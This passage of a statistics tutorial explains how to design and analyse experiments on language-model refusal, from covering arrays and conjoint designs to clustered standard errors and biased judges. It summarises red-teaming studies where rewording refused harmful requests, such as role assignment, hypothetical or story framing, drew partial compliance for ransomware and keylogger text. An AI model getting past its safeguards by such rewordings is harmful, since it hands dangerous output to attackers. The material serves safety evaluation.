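No failure needed more than six conditions. Pairwise tests would have missed 3% to 38% of these failures, and tests of every triple would have missed 1% to 13%. Covering every triple of settings for ten two-level factors takes only 13 tests. However, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo explain in an earlier paper, *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (2004), that only 109 of 342 medical device recalls had enough information to count the conditions, and that some browser and server reports were ambiguous.

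Kuhn, Kacker and Lei suggest that software failures may take only a few conditions to trigger because most branches in computer code depend on few variables. In five avionics systems, 74% of the branching expressions they counted involved only one variable. A language model's refusals don't come from explicit branches like these, so there is little reason to expect the same percentages.

Covering arrays also work best when a bad combination fails every time. If a combination causes unsafe compliance on 5% of runs, a single test will usually miss it, and a tester needs to run it 59 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

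A covering array can find a failure, but it does not estimate the effects of the factors. The array's six results are too few to estimate ten main effects and an overall mean. Suppose that each combination of settings either always fails or always passes, and that only test 4 fails. Test 4 contains 45 pairs of settings, and 30 of them also occur in tests that passed. Any of the other 15 pairs could be the cause, as could a combination of three or more settings. The team could then run a small factorial experiment on the suspect factors. The 12-run Plackett-Burman design also covers every pair of settings, for up to 11 factors, and its extra runs make it possible to estimate the main effects.

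### Covering arrays in tests of AI models

Safety researchers have begun to use these ideas. *ASTRAL* (2025) generates unsafe test prompts that cover combinations of harm category, writing style and persuasion technique. It suggests using combinatorial testing to choose a smaller set.

Sorokin and colleagues compared tests covering every four-way combination of features with *ASTRAL*, random selection and an evolutionary search on six language models. The evolutionary search keeps changing the prompts that came closest to causing a failure. The four-way tests found about as many failures as random selection. On average, the evolutionary search had a failure rate 2.2 times that of the best alternative, but its failures were less varied in four of the six models. For Mistral 7B, its failures fell into 82% of the clusters of similar failures, compared with 90% for the four-way tests.

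*M3-Test* (Wan and Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on combined changes, although it measured correct answers to questions about images rather than refusal. Wan and Wang distorted the images in five ways, such as blurring, and the questions in five ways, such as typing errors, each at four strengths. Pairing each of the 20 image changes with each of the 20 question changes gave 400 combinations. Two Qwen models failed under at least one combination on 26% and 29% of the questions they had answered correctly under all 40 single changes. Part of the reason is that each question had ten times as many chances to fail under the combinations. But when Wan and Wang repeated the tests, about 90% of the failures recurred and fewer than 1% of matched successes became failures, so random variation explains little of the result.

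They also compared ways of choosing 25 of the 400 combinations. Pairwise covering arrays found 53% and 57% of the vulnerable questions for the two Qwen models, while testing the strongest distortions first found 65% and 68%. Starting with the combinations that had most often caused failures in other models found 80% for both models.

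## When is a conjoint design the better choice?

A conjoint design works well when an experiment has many attributes (the usual word for factors in this kind of study) or some of them have many levels. The experimenter draws each combination at random instead of planning which ones to run. In one survey, Hainmueller and colleagues asked 311 people to rate imaginary presidential candidates described by eight attributes, such as religion, income and age. The attributes had 186,624 possible combinations, and the respondents saw 3,466 candidates, less than 2% of that number. This was enough to estimate that military service raised a candidate's rating by 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, with a standard error of 0.01.

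### The procedure

An experiment on refusal could follow four steps.

1. List the attributes and their levels. A team might choose five languages, six framings, five claimed occupations, four kinds of picture, three system prompts and two carriers, which have 3,600 combinations.
2. For each test, pick a base request and draw a level of every attribute at random. The resulting description is called a profile, and the team turns it into a prompt.
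3. Send each prompt in a new conversation and record whether the model refuses.
4. Regress the outcome (1 for a refusal, 0 otherwise) on indicator variables for the levels.

If the team draws every attribute independently, the regression does little more than compare averages. If the model refuses 31% of the French profiles and 24% of the English ones, the estimated effect of French is 7 percentage points. The French and English profiles also differ in framing, picture and other attributes, but random drawing balances these differences on average.

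Surveys have to limit how much each person reads. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) studied 11 attributes of imaginary AI systems but showed each of the 1,163 participants only seven of them. A language model can take in a longer profile, but a prompt with ten unusual features may not resemble anything a user would send. The team can avoid such prompts by making most attributes likely to be absent.

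### The average marginal component effect

Hainmueller and colleagues call the quantity that this regression estimates the average marginal component effect, or AMCE. For a single profile, the AMCE of changing an attribute from level $a_0$ to level $a_1$ is

$$\text{AMCE}(a_1, a_0) = \sum_x E\left[Y_i(a_1, x) - Y_i(a_0, x)\right] p(x).$$

Here $x$ is a combination of levels of the other attributes, and $p(x)$ is its probability. $Y_i(a_1, x)$ is the outcome for base request $i$ with those levels, and $E$ averages over base requests. If every attribute has two levels and all combinations are equally likely, the AMCE is the same as the main effect in a full factorial. (In a survey, $i$ is a respondent. If respondents compare profiles, the average also covers the attributes of the competing profile.)

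The sum includes only combinations that are possible with both levels. In a second survey, about immigration, Hainmueller and colleagues showed doctors and other highly skilled workers only with at least some college education. The effect of having no formal education is therefore an average over the other occupations. The analyst has to estimate it within each occupation and then average, because a simple comparison of means would mix the effect of education with that of occupation.

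### What the assumptions mean for a model

The definition depends on three assumptions. The first is that the response to a profile does not depend on when the profile appears or what came before it. A survey respondent may compare a candidate with earlier ones, so Hainmueller and colleagues suggest estimating the effects separately for each round of questions. In the immigration survey, the penalty for needing an interpreter ranged from 0.13 to 0.19 over five rounds, and the differences between rounds were not significant.

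With a language model, starting a new conversation for each profile prevents carryover, but the provider could still update the model during the experiment. Sending the profiles in random order keeps an update from coinciding with a change in one attribute, and comparing early and late batches may reveal the update.

The second assumption is that the order of the profiles within a question doesn't matter, which applies only when the respondent sees several profiles at once. The order of attributes within a profile can matter even when there is only one profile, because a model may react differently to a claim of authority depending on whether it comes before or after the request. The team can test for this by randomising the order of the attributes.

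Third, the attributes must be assigned at random, and every combination in the definition must have some chance of appearing. Software can guarantee this when it draws the profiles, but discarding some profiles later can undo it. To avoid a similar problem, Zhou and colleagues kept a request in their component-translation study only if all nine of its versions passed the quality check.

### Why refusal calls for single profiles

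Many conjoint surveys ask people to choose between two profiles, as voters choose between candidates. This format is poorly suited to measuring refusal because one profile in every pair has to win, so the average rate of being chosen is always 50%. A model that refuses 99% of requests would have the same average as one that refuses 1%. The choices could show which features make a request relatively more acceptable, but not how often the model would refuse it.

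Putting two requests in one prompt also creates a new kind of input. If one of the requests is harmful, the model may refuse to choose between them.

Ratings of single profiles and choices between pairs can give different results, even when the respondents are people. In the candidate survey, an income of $5.1 million lowered ratings by 0.031 compared with an income of $32,000, but it had almost no effect when respondents chose between two candidates.

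In *MoCa*, Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested language models using something close to the single-profile format. They gave the models one story at a time and asked whether a person had caused an outcome or whether an action was morally permissible. They calculated AMCEs for features such as whether the harm was avoidable. However, the stories came from 24 published papers, and experts labelled their features afterwards. The features were not randomized, so a feature's apparent effect could come from something else in the stories that contain it.

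The false-refusal experiment by Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues is closer to a conjoint design for refusal, because they drew combinations of persona and prompt at random. But they randomized only these two attributes and reported odds rather than AMCEs.

### How an AMCE can change sign

The AMCE depends on $p(x)$, the distribution of the other attributes. Suppose a team studies false refusals of harmless questions using two attributes, whether the user claims to be a nurse and the subject of the question.

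| Subject | No claim | Claims to be a nurse | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medication | 30% | 10% | −20 points |
| Computer security | 10% | 20% | +10 points |

If a share $p$ of the questions are about medication, the AMCE of the claim is $-20p + 10(1-p) = 10 - 30p$ points. If half are about medication, the claim lowers refusals by 5 points. If only 20% are, it raises them by 4 points. The model behaves the same way in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from the mix of questions.

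*Improving the External Validity of Conjoint Analysis* (de la Cuesta, Egami and Imai, 2022) uses "uniform AMCE" for the AMCE with equal weights and "population AMCE" for the AMCE weighted by the distribution in a target population. The two differ only if the attribute interacts with others and the target distribution is not uniform. In the example, the interaction is −30 points and the share of medication questions falls by 0.3, so the AMCE rises by −30 × −0.3 = 9 points.

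A review of political science articles from 2014 to 2018 found that 88% of conjoint studies gave equal weight to every level of an attribute. Equal weights can produce unrealistic profiles. In Ono and Burden's study of candidates' gender, two-thirds of the imaginary Republicans were neutral on abortion or pro-choice. Among 296 real Republican legislators, one was pro-choice and two were neutral.

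De la Cuesta and colleagues reanalysed that study. For congressional candidates, the uniform AMCE of being a woman was −0.09 percentage points, practically zero. It was −1.98 points when the candidates' other attributes followed their distribution among real Republican legislators, and +5.69 points when they followed the distribution among Democrats. For presidential candidates, the choice of distribution made little difference because gender hardly interacted with the other attributes.

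The 95% interval for the Democratic figure runs from 4.13 to 7.25 points, but it comes from a simulation that treats a model fitted to the original data as the truth. The interval therefore shows how precise a new experiment could be and omits the uncertainty in the fitted model. De la Cuesta and colleagues also estimated the effects from the original data, by averaging the coefficients of a model with all two-factor interactions. Those intervals were much wider, and for both offices together they included zero for each party.

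### Choosing a realistic distribution

De la Cuesta and colleagues propose three ways to build the target distribution into an experiment.

| Design | How the experimenter draws profiles | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | Whole profiles, as often as they occur in the target population | The frequency of every combination |
| Marginal | Each attribute separately, at its real frequency | The frequency of each level, and no interactions among three or more attributes |
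| Mixed | Equal chances for the attribute of interest, real frequencies for the rest | The frequency of every combination of the other attributes |

The marginal design can work without the frequencies of combinations if attributes interact only in pairs, because the only frequencies that affect an attribute's AMCE are then those of the other attributes' individual levels. If three attributes interact, the AMCE of each also depends on how often the levels of the other two occur together.

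The mixed design helps with rare features. If 1% of users claim to be nurses, a joint design with 4,000 profiles would include about 40 such claims, while a mixed design would include 2,000.

A team that has already run an experiment with equal weights can reweight the responses, but this reduces precision. De la Cuesta and colleagues measure the loss with the effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2 / \sum w^2$, where $w$ is the weight of each response. In the nurse example, changing the share of medication questions from 50% to 20% gives weights of 0.4 and 1.6, so 1,000 responses have an effective sample size of about 735. If ten independent attributes each needed the same correction, the effective sample size would be only about 46. The team can instead average the coefficients of a fitted model, as de la Cuesta and colleagues did for the gender study. This assumes that interactions among three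 or more attributes are negligible.

To study refusal, a developer could take the frequencies from its own logs. These would suit a study of false refusals among ordinary users, but they would be less suitable for studying unsafe compliance, because people who want harmful answers can choose whichever framing works best. De la Cuesta and colleagues also allow hypothetical target distributions, so a developer could calculate separate AMCEs for ordinary users and determined attackers.

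Hainmueller and colleagues warn that a researcher could pick weights that exaggerate an effect, and they recommend equal weights by default. Choosing the target distribution before seeing the results would address this concern while keeping the profiles realistic.

### Measuring interactions

A conjoint experiment can also estimate interactions. When a factor has more than two levels, the usual measure, a difference of differences, depends on which levels the analyst picks as the baseline. The next table gives invented rates of unsafe compliance.

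| | No picture | Blank image | Official document |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 4% | 5% | 6% |
| Story | 12% | 13% | 38% |

The story adds 8 points with no picture, 8 with the blank image and 32 with the document. If "no picture" is the baseline, the story's interaction is 0 with the blank image and 24 points with the document. If the document is the baseline, the story's interaction is −24 points with both the blank image and no picture. The choice of baseline decides whether the blank image appears to interact with the story. When software automatically removes small interactions from a large model, that choice can also affect which ones it keeps.

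In *Causal Interaction*, Egami and Imai (2017) start with the total effect of a combination of attributes. Their average marginal interaction effect, published in 2019, is that total minus the average effect of each attribute. Moving from a plain request with no picture to a story with a document raises the rate by 34 points. The story's average effect is 16 points and the document's is 14, so the interaction is 4 points.

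Changing the baseline changes the individual values but not the differences between them. For a story with no picture, the same calculation gives 8 − 16 = −8 points, which is 12 points below the value for a story with a document. If the baseline is a plain request with a document, the two values become 4 and 16 points, still 12 points apart. An analyst can therefore use any baseline to rank combinations by how far they depart from the sum of their separate effects.

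Interactions need far more data than AMCEs. Suppose a team collects 4,000 independent responses and the refusal rate is around 20%. For attributes with two levels, the standard error is about 1.3 points for an AMCE and 2.5 for an interaction. If the attributes have six levels each, it is 2.2 points for a comparison of two levels and 7.6 for an interaction. (Real responses to the same base request are correlated, which usually calls for larger standard errors.)

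The immigration survey had this problem even with 14,018 profiles. Being a doctor rather than a janitor raised the chance of admission by 0.22 for immigrants with no plans to work and by 0.07 for those with a job contract, each with a standard error of 0.06. The difference of 0.15 is large, but its standard error is about 0.085 if the two estimates are roughly independent, so it falls just short of significance.

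### The Moral Machine experiments

Researchers have used conjoint analysis to study many language models' responses to moral dilemmas. In the original Moral Machine experiment, people in 233 countries and territories made 40 million decisions about whether a self-driving car with failed brakes should continue and kill one group or swerve and kill another. Takemoto (2023) put such dilemmas to language models as text in *The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models*.

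The scenarios vary nine attributes. Six are the characters' species, age, gender, fitness, social status and number. The other three are whether the car has to swerve to save a group, whether the group consists of passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Takemoto generated 50,000 scenarios at random but ran GPT-4 on only 10,000 because of the cost.

In *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024), Ahmad and Takemoto extended the comparison to 52 models, most of which answered 10,000 or 50,000 scenarios. Both studies summarise a model by its nine AMCEs and calculate their Euclidean distance from the human ones:

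$$D = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{9} (m_k - h_k)^2},$$

where $m_k$ is the model's AMCE for attribute $k$ and $h_k$ is the human one.

The distance does not distinguish exaggerated preferences from weak ones. People's AMCE for saving humans over pets is about 0.6, and GPT-4's is above 0.9. A model with an AMCE of 0.3 would be about as far from people on this attribute but would choose pets much more often. A model that answered at random would have AMCEs near zero and could be as far from people as a model with consistent but different preferences. The nine separate AMCEs are therefore more informative than the distance.

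An update can reverse a model's preferences. One version of Gemini 1.5 Flash favoured passengers over pedestrians, with an AMCE of about 0.7, and a later version favoured pedestrians just as strongly. Pooling responses from both versions would give an AMCE near zero that described neither version.

*Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (Takemoto, January 2026) compared 75 model configurations with 0.27 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Standard models answered 10,000 scenarios and reasoning models answered 5,000. The distance between model and human AMCEs scaled as model size to the power −0.10, so a model ten times as large was about 21% closer to the human values. Reasoning models were closer than standard models of similar size, especially among smaller models.

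Model size explained half of the variation in the logarithm of distance. The proprietary models' sizes are estimates, and larger models also differ in their training. Takemoto controlled for model family and release date but acknowledges that this does not isolate the effect of size.

### Missing and refused answers

The first Moral Machine study excluded invalid answers, meaning those that did not clearly choose one of the two cases. About 5% of answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were invalid, compared with 20% of those from the 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. The 13-billion-parameter version gave almost no valid answers, so Takemoto left it out.

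Excluding answers can bias an AMCE because the attributes may affect whether the model answers, so the profiles with valid answers may not be random even though the original profiles were. Suppose the missing fifth of Llama 2's answers are spread evenly over an attribute's scenarios. If each missing answer could have been either choice, the AMCE for the full set is within 0.2 of 0.8 times the reported value. It could therefore have the opposite sign from any reported AMCE smaller than 0.25. Takemoto describes Llama 2's tendency to save men over women as mild, so the AMCE for that tendency may be this small.

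In a safety experiment, excluding refusals can reverse the conclusion. Suppose a team sends 100 harmful requests in plain wording and the same 100 rewritten as stories.

| | Refusals | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 90 | 8 | 2 |
| Story | 40 | 30 | 30 |

The story raises unsafe compliance from 8% to 30% of all requests. But the harmful share of the answers falls from 80% to 50%, so an analysis of the answers alone would make the story seem to improve safety. A team should keep every profile in the analysis and give refusals and unusable replies their own labels.

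### Does an AMCE show what most people prefer?

In election studies, an AMCE reflects both how many voters prefer an attribute and how strongly each voter cares about it. A positive AMCE therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most voters prefer candidates with that attribute, although researchers often interpret it that way. The political scientists Abramson, Koçak and Magazinnik criticised this interpretation.

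Suppose three voters choose between randomly drawn candidates. Two of them prefer women, but only when the candidates are tied on two other attributes, each with two levels. Candidates tie on both a quarter of the time, so being a woman raises a candidate's chance of winning each of these two votes by 12.5 percentage points. The third voter always prefers men, so being a woman lowers the chance of winning that vote by 50 points. The AMCE is (12.5 + 12.5 − 50)/3, or about −8 points, although two of the three voters would choose a woman over an otherwise identical man.

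Bansak and colleagues replied that the AMCE still measures an attribute's effect on a candidate's expected vote share, which is important in elections. In the example, women would receive about 8 points less of the vote on average. The two sides disagree mainly about whether researchers should ask about majority preference or expected vote share, since neither can substitute for the other.

In a refusal study, base requests correspond to voters. Suppose a framing makes 60 of 100 requests 5 percentage points less likely to be refused and the other 40 requests 20 points more likely. The AMCE is +5 points, although most requests become less likely to be refused. A developer needs the AMCE to know how the framing changes the total number of refusals, just as a candidate may want to know the expected vote, but needs the effect on each request to know how widespread the effect is.

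The effect on a single request is easier to measure than a single voter's preference, because the team can repeat the request as often as it likes.

### Comparing the three designs

| | Full factorial | Fractional factorial | Conjoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of attributes | Few, such as five with two levels each (32 cells) | More, such as 11 with two levels each in 12 runs | Many, such as 13 with up to six levels each |
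| Interactions | All of them | Only those that the chosen runs can separate | Any pair in principle, but with large standard errors |
| Realism | Usually gives every combination equal weight | The design dictates the combinations | Can match real frequencies, but may produce odd prompts |

Fractional and conjoint designs both leave out most combinations. In a fractional design, an interaction can bias a particular main effect through aliasing, and adding base requests does not remove that bias. Interactions left out of the regression in a conjoint design mostly act as random noise, which the team can reduce by adding profiles. A fractional design is usually more precise when the team has only a few dozen runs and good reason to expect small interactions.

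A conjoint design is also more practical when new inputs are easy to make. Software can quickly assemble thousands of different text prompts, but a conjoint design that varied the content of a video might need a new clip for almost every profile. A team could instead draw from a small library of clips, or use a factorial design for the video and vary only the text at random.

Conjoint designs are poor at detecting failures that require a rare combination of features. If a failure needs four particular features and each appears in half of the profiles, one profile in 16 contains all four. If each feature appears in a tenth of the profiles, as it might in a realistic distribution, only one in 10,000 does. A team that suspects a specific combination should therefore run a small full factorial on those four features, which needs only 16 cells.

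## How certain is an estimated effect, and does it hold for other models?

Most of the standard errors so far treat each response as independent evidence. In a real experiment, the same base requests are used in many cells, often several times, and responses to the same request tend to be similar. An estimate also depends on the choice of wordings, judge and model, so an experimenter who ignores these will be too confident in the result.

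### Five sources of variation

| Source | What varies | What reduces the error |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | The response to an identical input | More runs per input |
| Base requests | How often the model refuses, and how much a factor matters | More requests |
| Wordings | The effects of different versions of one level | More wordings per level |
| Judges | How strict they are, and about what | More judges, or human labels |
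| Models | The effect itself | More models |

Adding runs doesn't reduce the error from the other four sources. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) had three judge models rate 141 responses from a safety benchmark, using several versions of the judging instructions. Differences between judges, including disagreements about particular responses or instructions, made up 73% of the error variance in the average rating. Differences between the responses within each hazard category made up 21%, and repeated runs less than 0.5%. Using three judges and three versions of the instructions instead of one of each would lower the standard error by 49%, at nine times the cost. Running every combination eight times would cost 120 times as much and lower the error by only another 5%.

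These figures are for a single rate. In a comparison between cells, a judge's general strictness largely cancels out, but its disagreements about particular kinds of response may not.

### A thousand responses to twenty requests

Suppose a team runs 20 harmful requests 50 times each. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats test questions as a random sample from a larger population. If the model complies with request $i$ with probability $x_i$, and the team runs each of $n$ requests $K$ times, the variance of the average compliance rate is

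$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\text{Var}(x) + \frac{E[x(1-x)]}{K}\right).$$

In Miller's example, the probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so $\text{Var}(x)$ is 1/12 and $E[x(1-x)]$ is 1/6. With 20 requests and 50 runs of each, the variance is (1/12 + 1/300)/20 = 0.0043, and the standard error is 6.6 percentage points. A thousand independent responses would have a standard error of 1.6 points. The team's thousand responses give about the same precision as 58 independent ones.

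Increasing the runs from 50 to 5,000 per request would lower the standard error only to 6.5 points, whereas running 1,000 different requests once each would lower it to 1.6. (If the team cares only about these 20 requests, the first term drops out and the standard error is 1.3 points.)

Miller found that standard errors that account for related questions were 1.9 times as large as the usual ones on a test that translates each mathematics problem into several languages. They were 3 times as large on a reading test with many questions about each passage.

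Setting the model's temperature to zero, which makes it choose the most likely word at each step, does not solve the problem. In a version of Miller's example with one-word answers, the model would then always comply with some requests and always refuse the others. This would remove the randomness between runs but triple the variance between requests, from 1/12 to 1/4. The test would also use a setting that users may not have.

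### Pairing within requests

When every request runs in every cell, the experimenter can compare cells within each request and average the differences, which removes much of the variation between requests. Zhou and colleagues' component-translation study did this with 190 requests. In the Spanish swap for Mistral Small 4, the refusal label differed between the two versions for 30 requests, 28 in one direction and 2 in the other. The effect is (28 − 2)/190 = 13.7 points, with a standard error of 2.7 points. If each version had used a different set of 190 requests, the standard error would have been about 4 points, and reducing it to 2.7 would have taken slightly more than twice as many requests.

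Pairing does not remove differences in the effect from one request to another. If the effect of a story has a standard deviation of 20 points across requests, a team with 20 requests cannot get the standard error below 20/√20 ≈ 4.5 points, however often it runs each one.

### Bootstraps, estimating equations and mixed models

A bootstrap over requests is one of three common methods that allow for correlated responses. A computer draws 190 requests at random from the original 190, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It keeps every response to the requests it draws, recalculates the effect, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of the results is the 95% confidence interval. The computer must draw whole requests because responses to the same request are correlated. For the same reason, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in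 Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions rather than individual paraphrases.

Generalised estimating equations (GEE) fit a regression for the average response, then calculate standard errors from the variation between requests to allow for correlation within each request.

A mixed model gives each request its own baseline and its own effect:

$$\text{log-odds of refusal} = \beta_0 + u_i + (\beta_1 + v_i)\,x.$$

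Here $x$ is 0 for a plain request and 1 for a reframed one, $u_i$ is the difference between request $i$'s baseline and the average baseline, and $v_i$ is the difference between the effect of reframing on request $i$ and the average effect. Analysts often leave out $v_i$, which assumes that reframing affects every request equally. If it doesn't, the standard error of $\beta_1$ will be too small.

The coefficients from GEE and mixed models also differ in meaning. In an earlier example, reframing multiplied the odds of a harmful answer by 9 for each of two requests, but by only 5.4 when the odds were calculated from the average rate across both requests. A mixed model estimates the 9, and GEE estimates the 5.4.

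A bootstrap is enough for a simple difference between cells. GEE is convenient when a regression has several factors and the experimenter wants average effects. A mixed model is better when requests, wordings and judges all vary, or when the experimenter wants to know how much an effect differs between requests. With fewer than about 40 requests, the bootstrap and GEE tend to produce intervals that are too narrow.

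### An analysis of refusal boundaries

*Prompt Injection Evaluations* (Heverin, 2026) is an example of a study with clustered data. Heverin took harmful requests that the models had refused, 65 for GPT-4o and 66 for GPT-4.1, and reworded each one 25 times using five kinds of change, such as assigning the model a role or making the request hypothetical. He labelled each response by hand as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance.

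| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Rewordings that led to partial or full compliance | 4.4% | 5.3% |
| Requests with at least one such rewording | 27.7% | 31.8% |
| The same share if every rewording were equally likely to succeed | 67% | 74% |

The last row is calculated from the first. For GPT-4o, it is 1 − 0.956²⁵ = 67%. The real share is much lower because the failures are concentrated in a few requests. GPT-4o's 71 failures came from only 18. Even if they were spread evenly over those 18 requests, the variance of the overall failure rate would be about three times what 1,625 independent responses would give.

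Heverin used generalized estimating equations (GEE), with responses grouped by base request. The content of the request affected compliance more than the rewording did. GPT-4.1 complied at least partly with 24.0% of the reworded requests for ransomware text, 9.3% of those for keylogger code and none of those for malware code.

Heverin also used chi-squared tests, which treat all the responses as independent. A team that follows this analysis should avoid that assumption, because each request asks for only one type of output. The certainty of a comparison between types therefore depends on the number of requests of each type, which the paper does not report. The failure rate for malware code was zero, so its estimated coefficient in a logistic regression goes to minus infinity. An upper limit based on the number of requests is more informative. If a type had ten requests and none ever failed,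 as many as 26% of similar requests could still be vulnerable (the upper limit at 95% confidence).

The experiment also needs a control. Heverin checked that the models refused each original request but did not run it another 25 times, so some failures might have occurred without any rewording. Two of the five kinds of change also make the request less harmful, because they turn it into a request for a more abstract or less operational answer.

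### Power for interactions

In a balanced experiment with $N$ independent responses, a main effect has variance $4\sigma^2/N$. To estimate an interaction, the experimenter estimates the effect of one factor at each level of the other and takes the difference. Each estimate uses half the data and has variance $8\sigma^2/N$, so the difference has variance $16\sigma^2/N$. The standard error of an interaction is therefore twice that of a main effect.

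If reframing adds 15 points to typed requests and 25 to rendered ones, the main effect is 20 points and the interaction is 10. The interaction is half as large as the main effect, and its standard error is twice as large. Each difference multiplies the data needed by four, so detecting the interaction takes 16 times as much data as detecting the main effect. This is the rule in the title of the blog post *You need 16 times the sample size to estimate an interaction* (2018).

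| Interaction compared with main effect | Data needed compared with main effect |
|---|---|
| Twice as large | Same |
| Same size | 4 times |
| Half as large | 16 times |
| A quarter as large | 64 times |

An experiment with an 80% chance of detecting the main effect would have about an 11% chance of detecting an interaction half as large. Any estimate of that interaction that reached significance would be at least 2.8 times the true size. A team that runs a small experiment and reports only its significant interactions will therefore exaggerate them.

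Larger interactions are easier to detect, and *How Many Participants Do I Need to Test an Interaction?* points out that an interaction's expected size depends on its shape. If a story has an effect only when the request is rendered, the interaction is twice the story's main effect, so detecting either one takes the same amount of data. The interaction for misaligned answers in *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* had this shape.

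### Testing many effects

A design with three two-level factors has seven effects, so testing each one on five models takes 35 tests. If no effect were real and the tests were independent, the usual 5% threshold would give an 83% chance of at least one false positive.

Holm's method limits the chance of at least one false positive to 5%. The analyst sorts the $m$ p-values and compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, stopping at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method is less strict and limits the expected share of false positives among the significant results. It suits early screening, when a team will test the promising effects again.

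Zhou and colleagues planned six tests for their two main models. Three swaps had uncorrected p-values of 0.013, 0.013 and 0.021, and Holm's method raised all three to 0.065. Another test had the smallest p-value of the six, so the method multiplied the second smallest, 0.013, by five. The other two swaps got the same corrected value because a corrected p-value cannot be lower than the one before it in the ranking. When corrected for all 46 tests they ran on refusal, the Spanish swaps were significant under Benjamini-Hochberg (0.037) but not under Holm.

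The result depends on which tests count as one family, so the team should choose the family before it sees the data. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing models, corrects for every comparison between models, not only those the user reports. The team should also decide in advance on the main outcome, the scale, the judge and how to treat unusable responses. Zhou and colleagues recorded their six tests in the experiment's configuration before collecting the main data. They treated empty replies as missing. Counting ten empty replies from Gemini as non-refusals would have inflated the main comparison by 1.0 to 1.5 points.

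A team that wants to claim a factor has no effect needs to decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. It might set the limit at 3 points, and claim equivalence only if the whole confidence interval lies between −3 and +3. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* follows this approach. It also compares two samples from the same model, where any difference must be a false alarm.

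### When the judge errs more in one cell

A judge that errs more in one cell than in the others can create a false effect. Suppose 10% of responses are unsafe in all four cells of an experiment on stories and rendered text. The judge catches 90% of unsafe responses everywhere. It wrongly flags 2% of safe responses in three cells, but 15% in the fourth, where it mistakes vague, dramatic passages for harmful detail. (The figures are invented.)

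| | Each of the other three cells | Story, rendered |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 10% | 10% |
| Measured rate | 10.8% | 22.5% |
| Corrected with that cell's error rates | 10% | 10% |
| Corrected with average error rates | 6.5% | 20.4% |

The measured rates show an interaction of 11.7 points when there is none, and collecting more responses would only make this result look more certain.

To correct it, people label a random sample of responses in every cell. The team uses these labels to estimate $s$, the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, and $f$, the share of safe ones that it flags. If $p$ is the measured rate, the corrected rate is

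$$\frac{p - f}{s - f}.$$

For the fourth cell, this gives (0.225 − 0.15)/(0.90 − 0.15) = 10%. If the team instead uses 5.25%, the average of $f$ over all four cells, the false interaction grows to 13.8 points.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports the same problem in real comparisons between models. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5. One judge's raw labels put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a correction that used the same error rates for both models widened that gap to 33.0 points. A method that used human labels for each model separately correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at about 14 to 15 points.

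That method, PPI++, starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it using the judge's labels on the remaining responses. It gives the judge less weight when the judge is less accurate. In the invented example, 200 human labels in the fourth cell would have a standard error of 2.1 points by themselves, and adding many labels from the judge would lower it to about 1.8. With 200 human labels in each cell, the estimated interaction would have a standard error of about 2.6 points, small enough to reveal that the 11.7-point interaction was false.

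Errors of this size are realistic. The judge in the *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) missed 16.4% of hazardous responses and flagged 37.9% of safe ones. Even if these error rates were the same in every cell, a true effect of 20 points would appear as 20 × (0.836 − 0.379), or about 9 points. According to the benchmark's report, errors may vary between attacks and conditions and so may not cancel out. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found that a judge's reliability depends on the combination of attack and model.

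The sample of human labels must be large enough in each cell to show whether the judges err more in some cells than in others. Zhou and colleagues' audit of 185 responses had only five or six for each combination of model and cell, so it could check only overall agreement. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) shows that mistakes in the human labels also carry over into the judge's estimated error rates.

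### The same experiment on six models

Better statistics make an estimate more reliable for the model tested, but another model may respond differently. In *SameFact*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran the same 2 × 2 design on six models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools. In each of 300 pairs of scenarios, an agent was about to take an action, such as uploading a file, and a single fact made the action safe in one scenario and unsafe in the other. The outcome was the model's sensitivity to that fact, calculated as how often the model took the action when the action was safe minus how often it did so when the action was unsafe.

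One factor, the framing, was whether the model continued its task as usual or learned that it was at a checkpoint where its decision would only be recorded. The other, the choice of actions, was whether the model had to choose between the proposed action and stopping or could also take a different action. The table shows the effects on sensitivity in percentage points.

| Model | Checkpoint framing | Restricted choice | Interaction |
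|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | +13.1 | +13.1 | +12.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | +10.9 | −4.3 | +28.0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +16.4 | −6.3 | +18.9 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | +29.3 | +3.7 | +13.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | +11.1 | +20.4 | −24.1 |
| MiniMax-M3 | +8.4 | −0.4 | +16.1 |
| Average | +14.9 | +4.3 | +10.7 |

Restricting the choice made three models clearly more sensitive and two clearly less sensitive, a difference that the average of 4.3 points does not show. The average interaction is positive, but DeepSeek's is large and negative.

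Checkpoint framing has a positive main effect in all six models, but its effect is negative or near zero in some cells. With other actions available, the framing lowered Mistral's sensitivity by 3.1 points and raised MiniMax's by only 0.3. With the restricted choice, it lowered DeepSeek's by 1.0. The checkpoint condition also combined several instructions, so the experiment cannot show which of them mattered.

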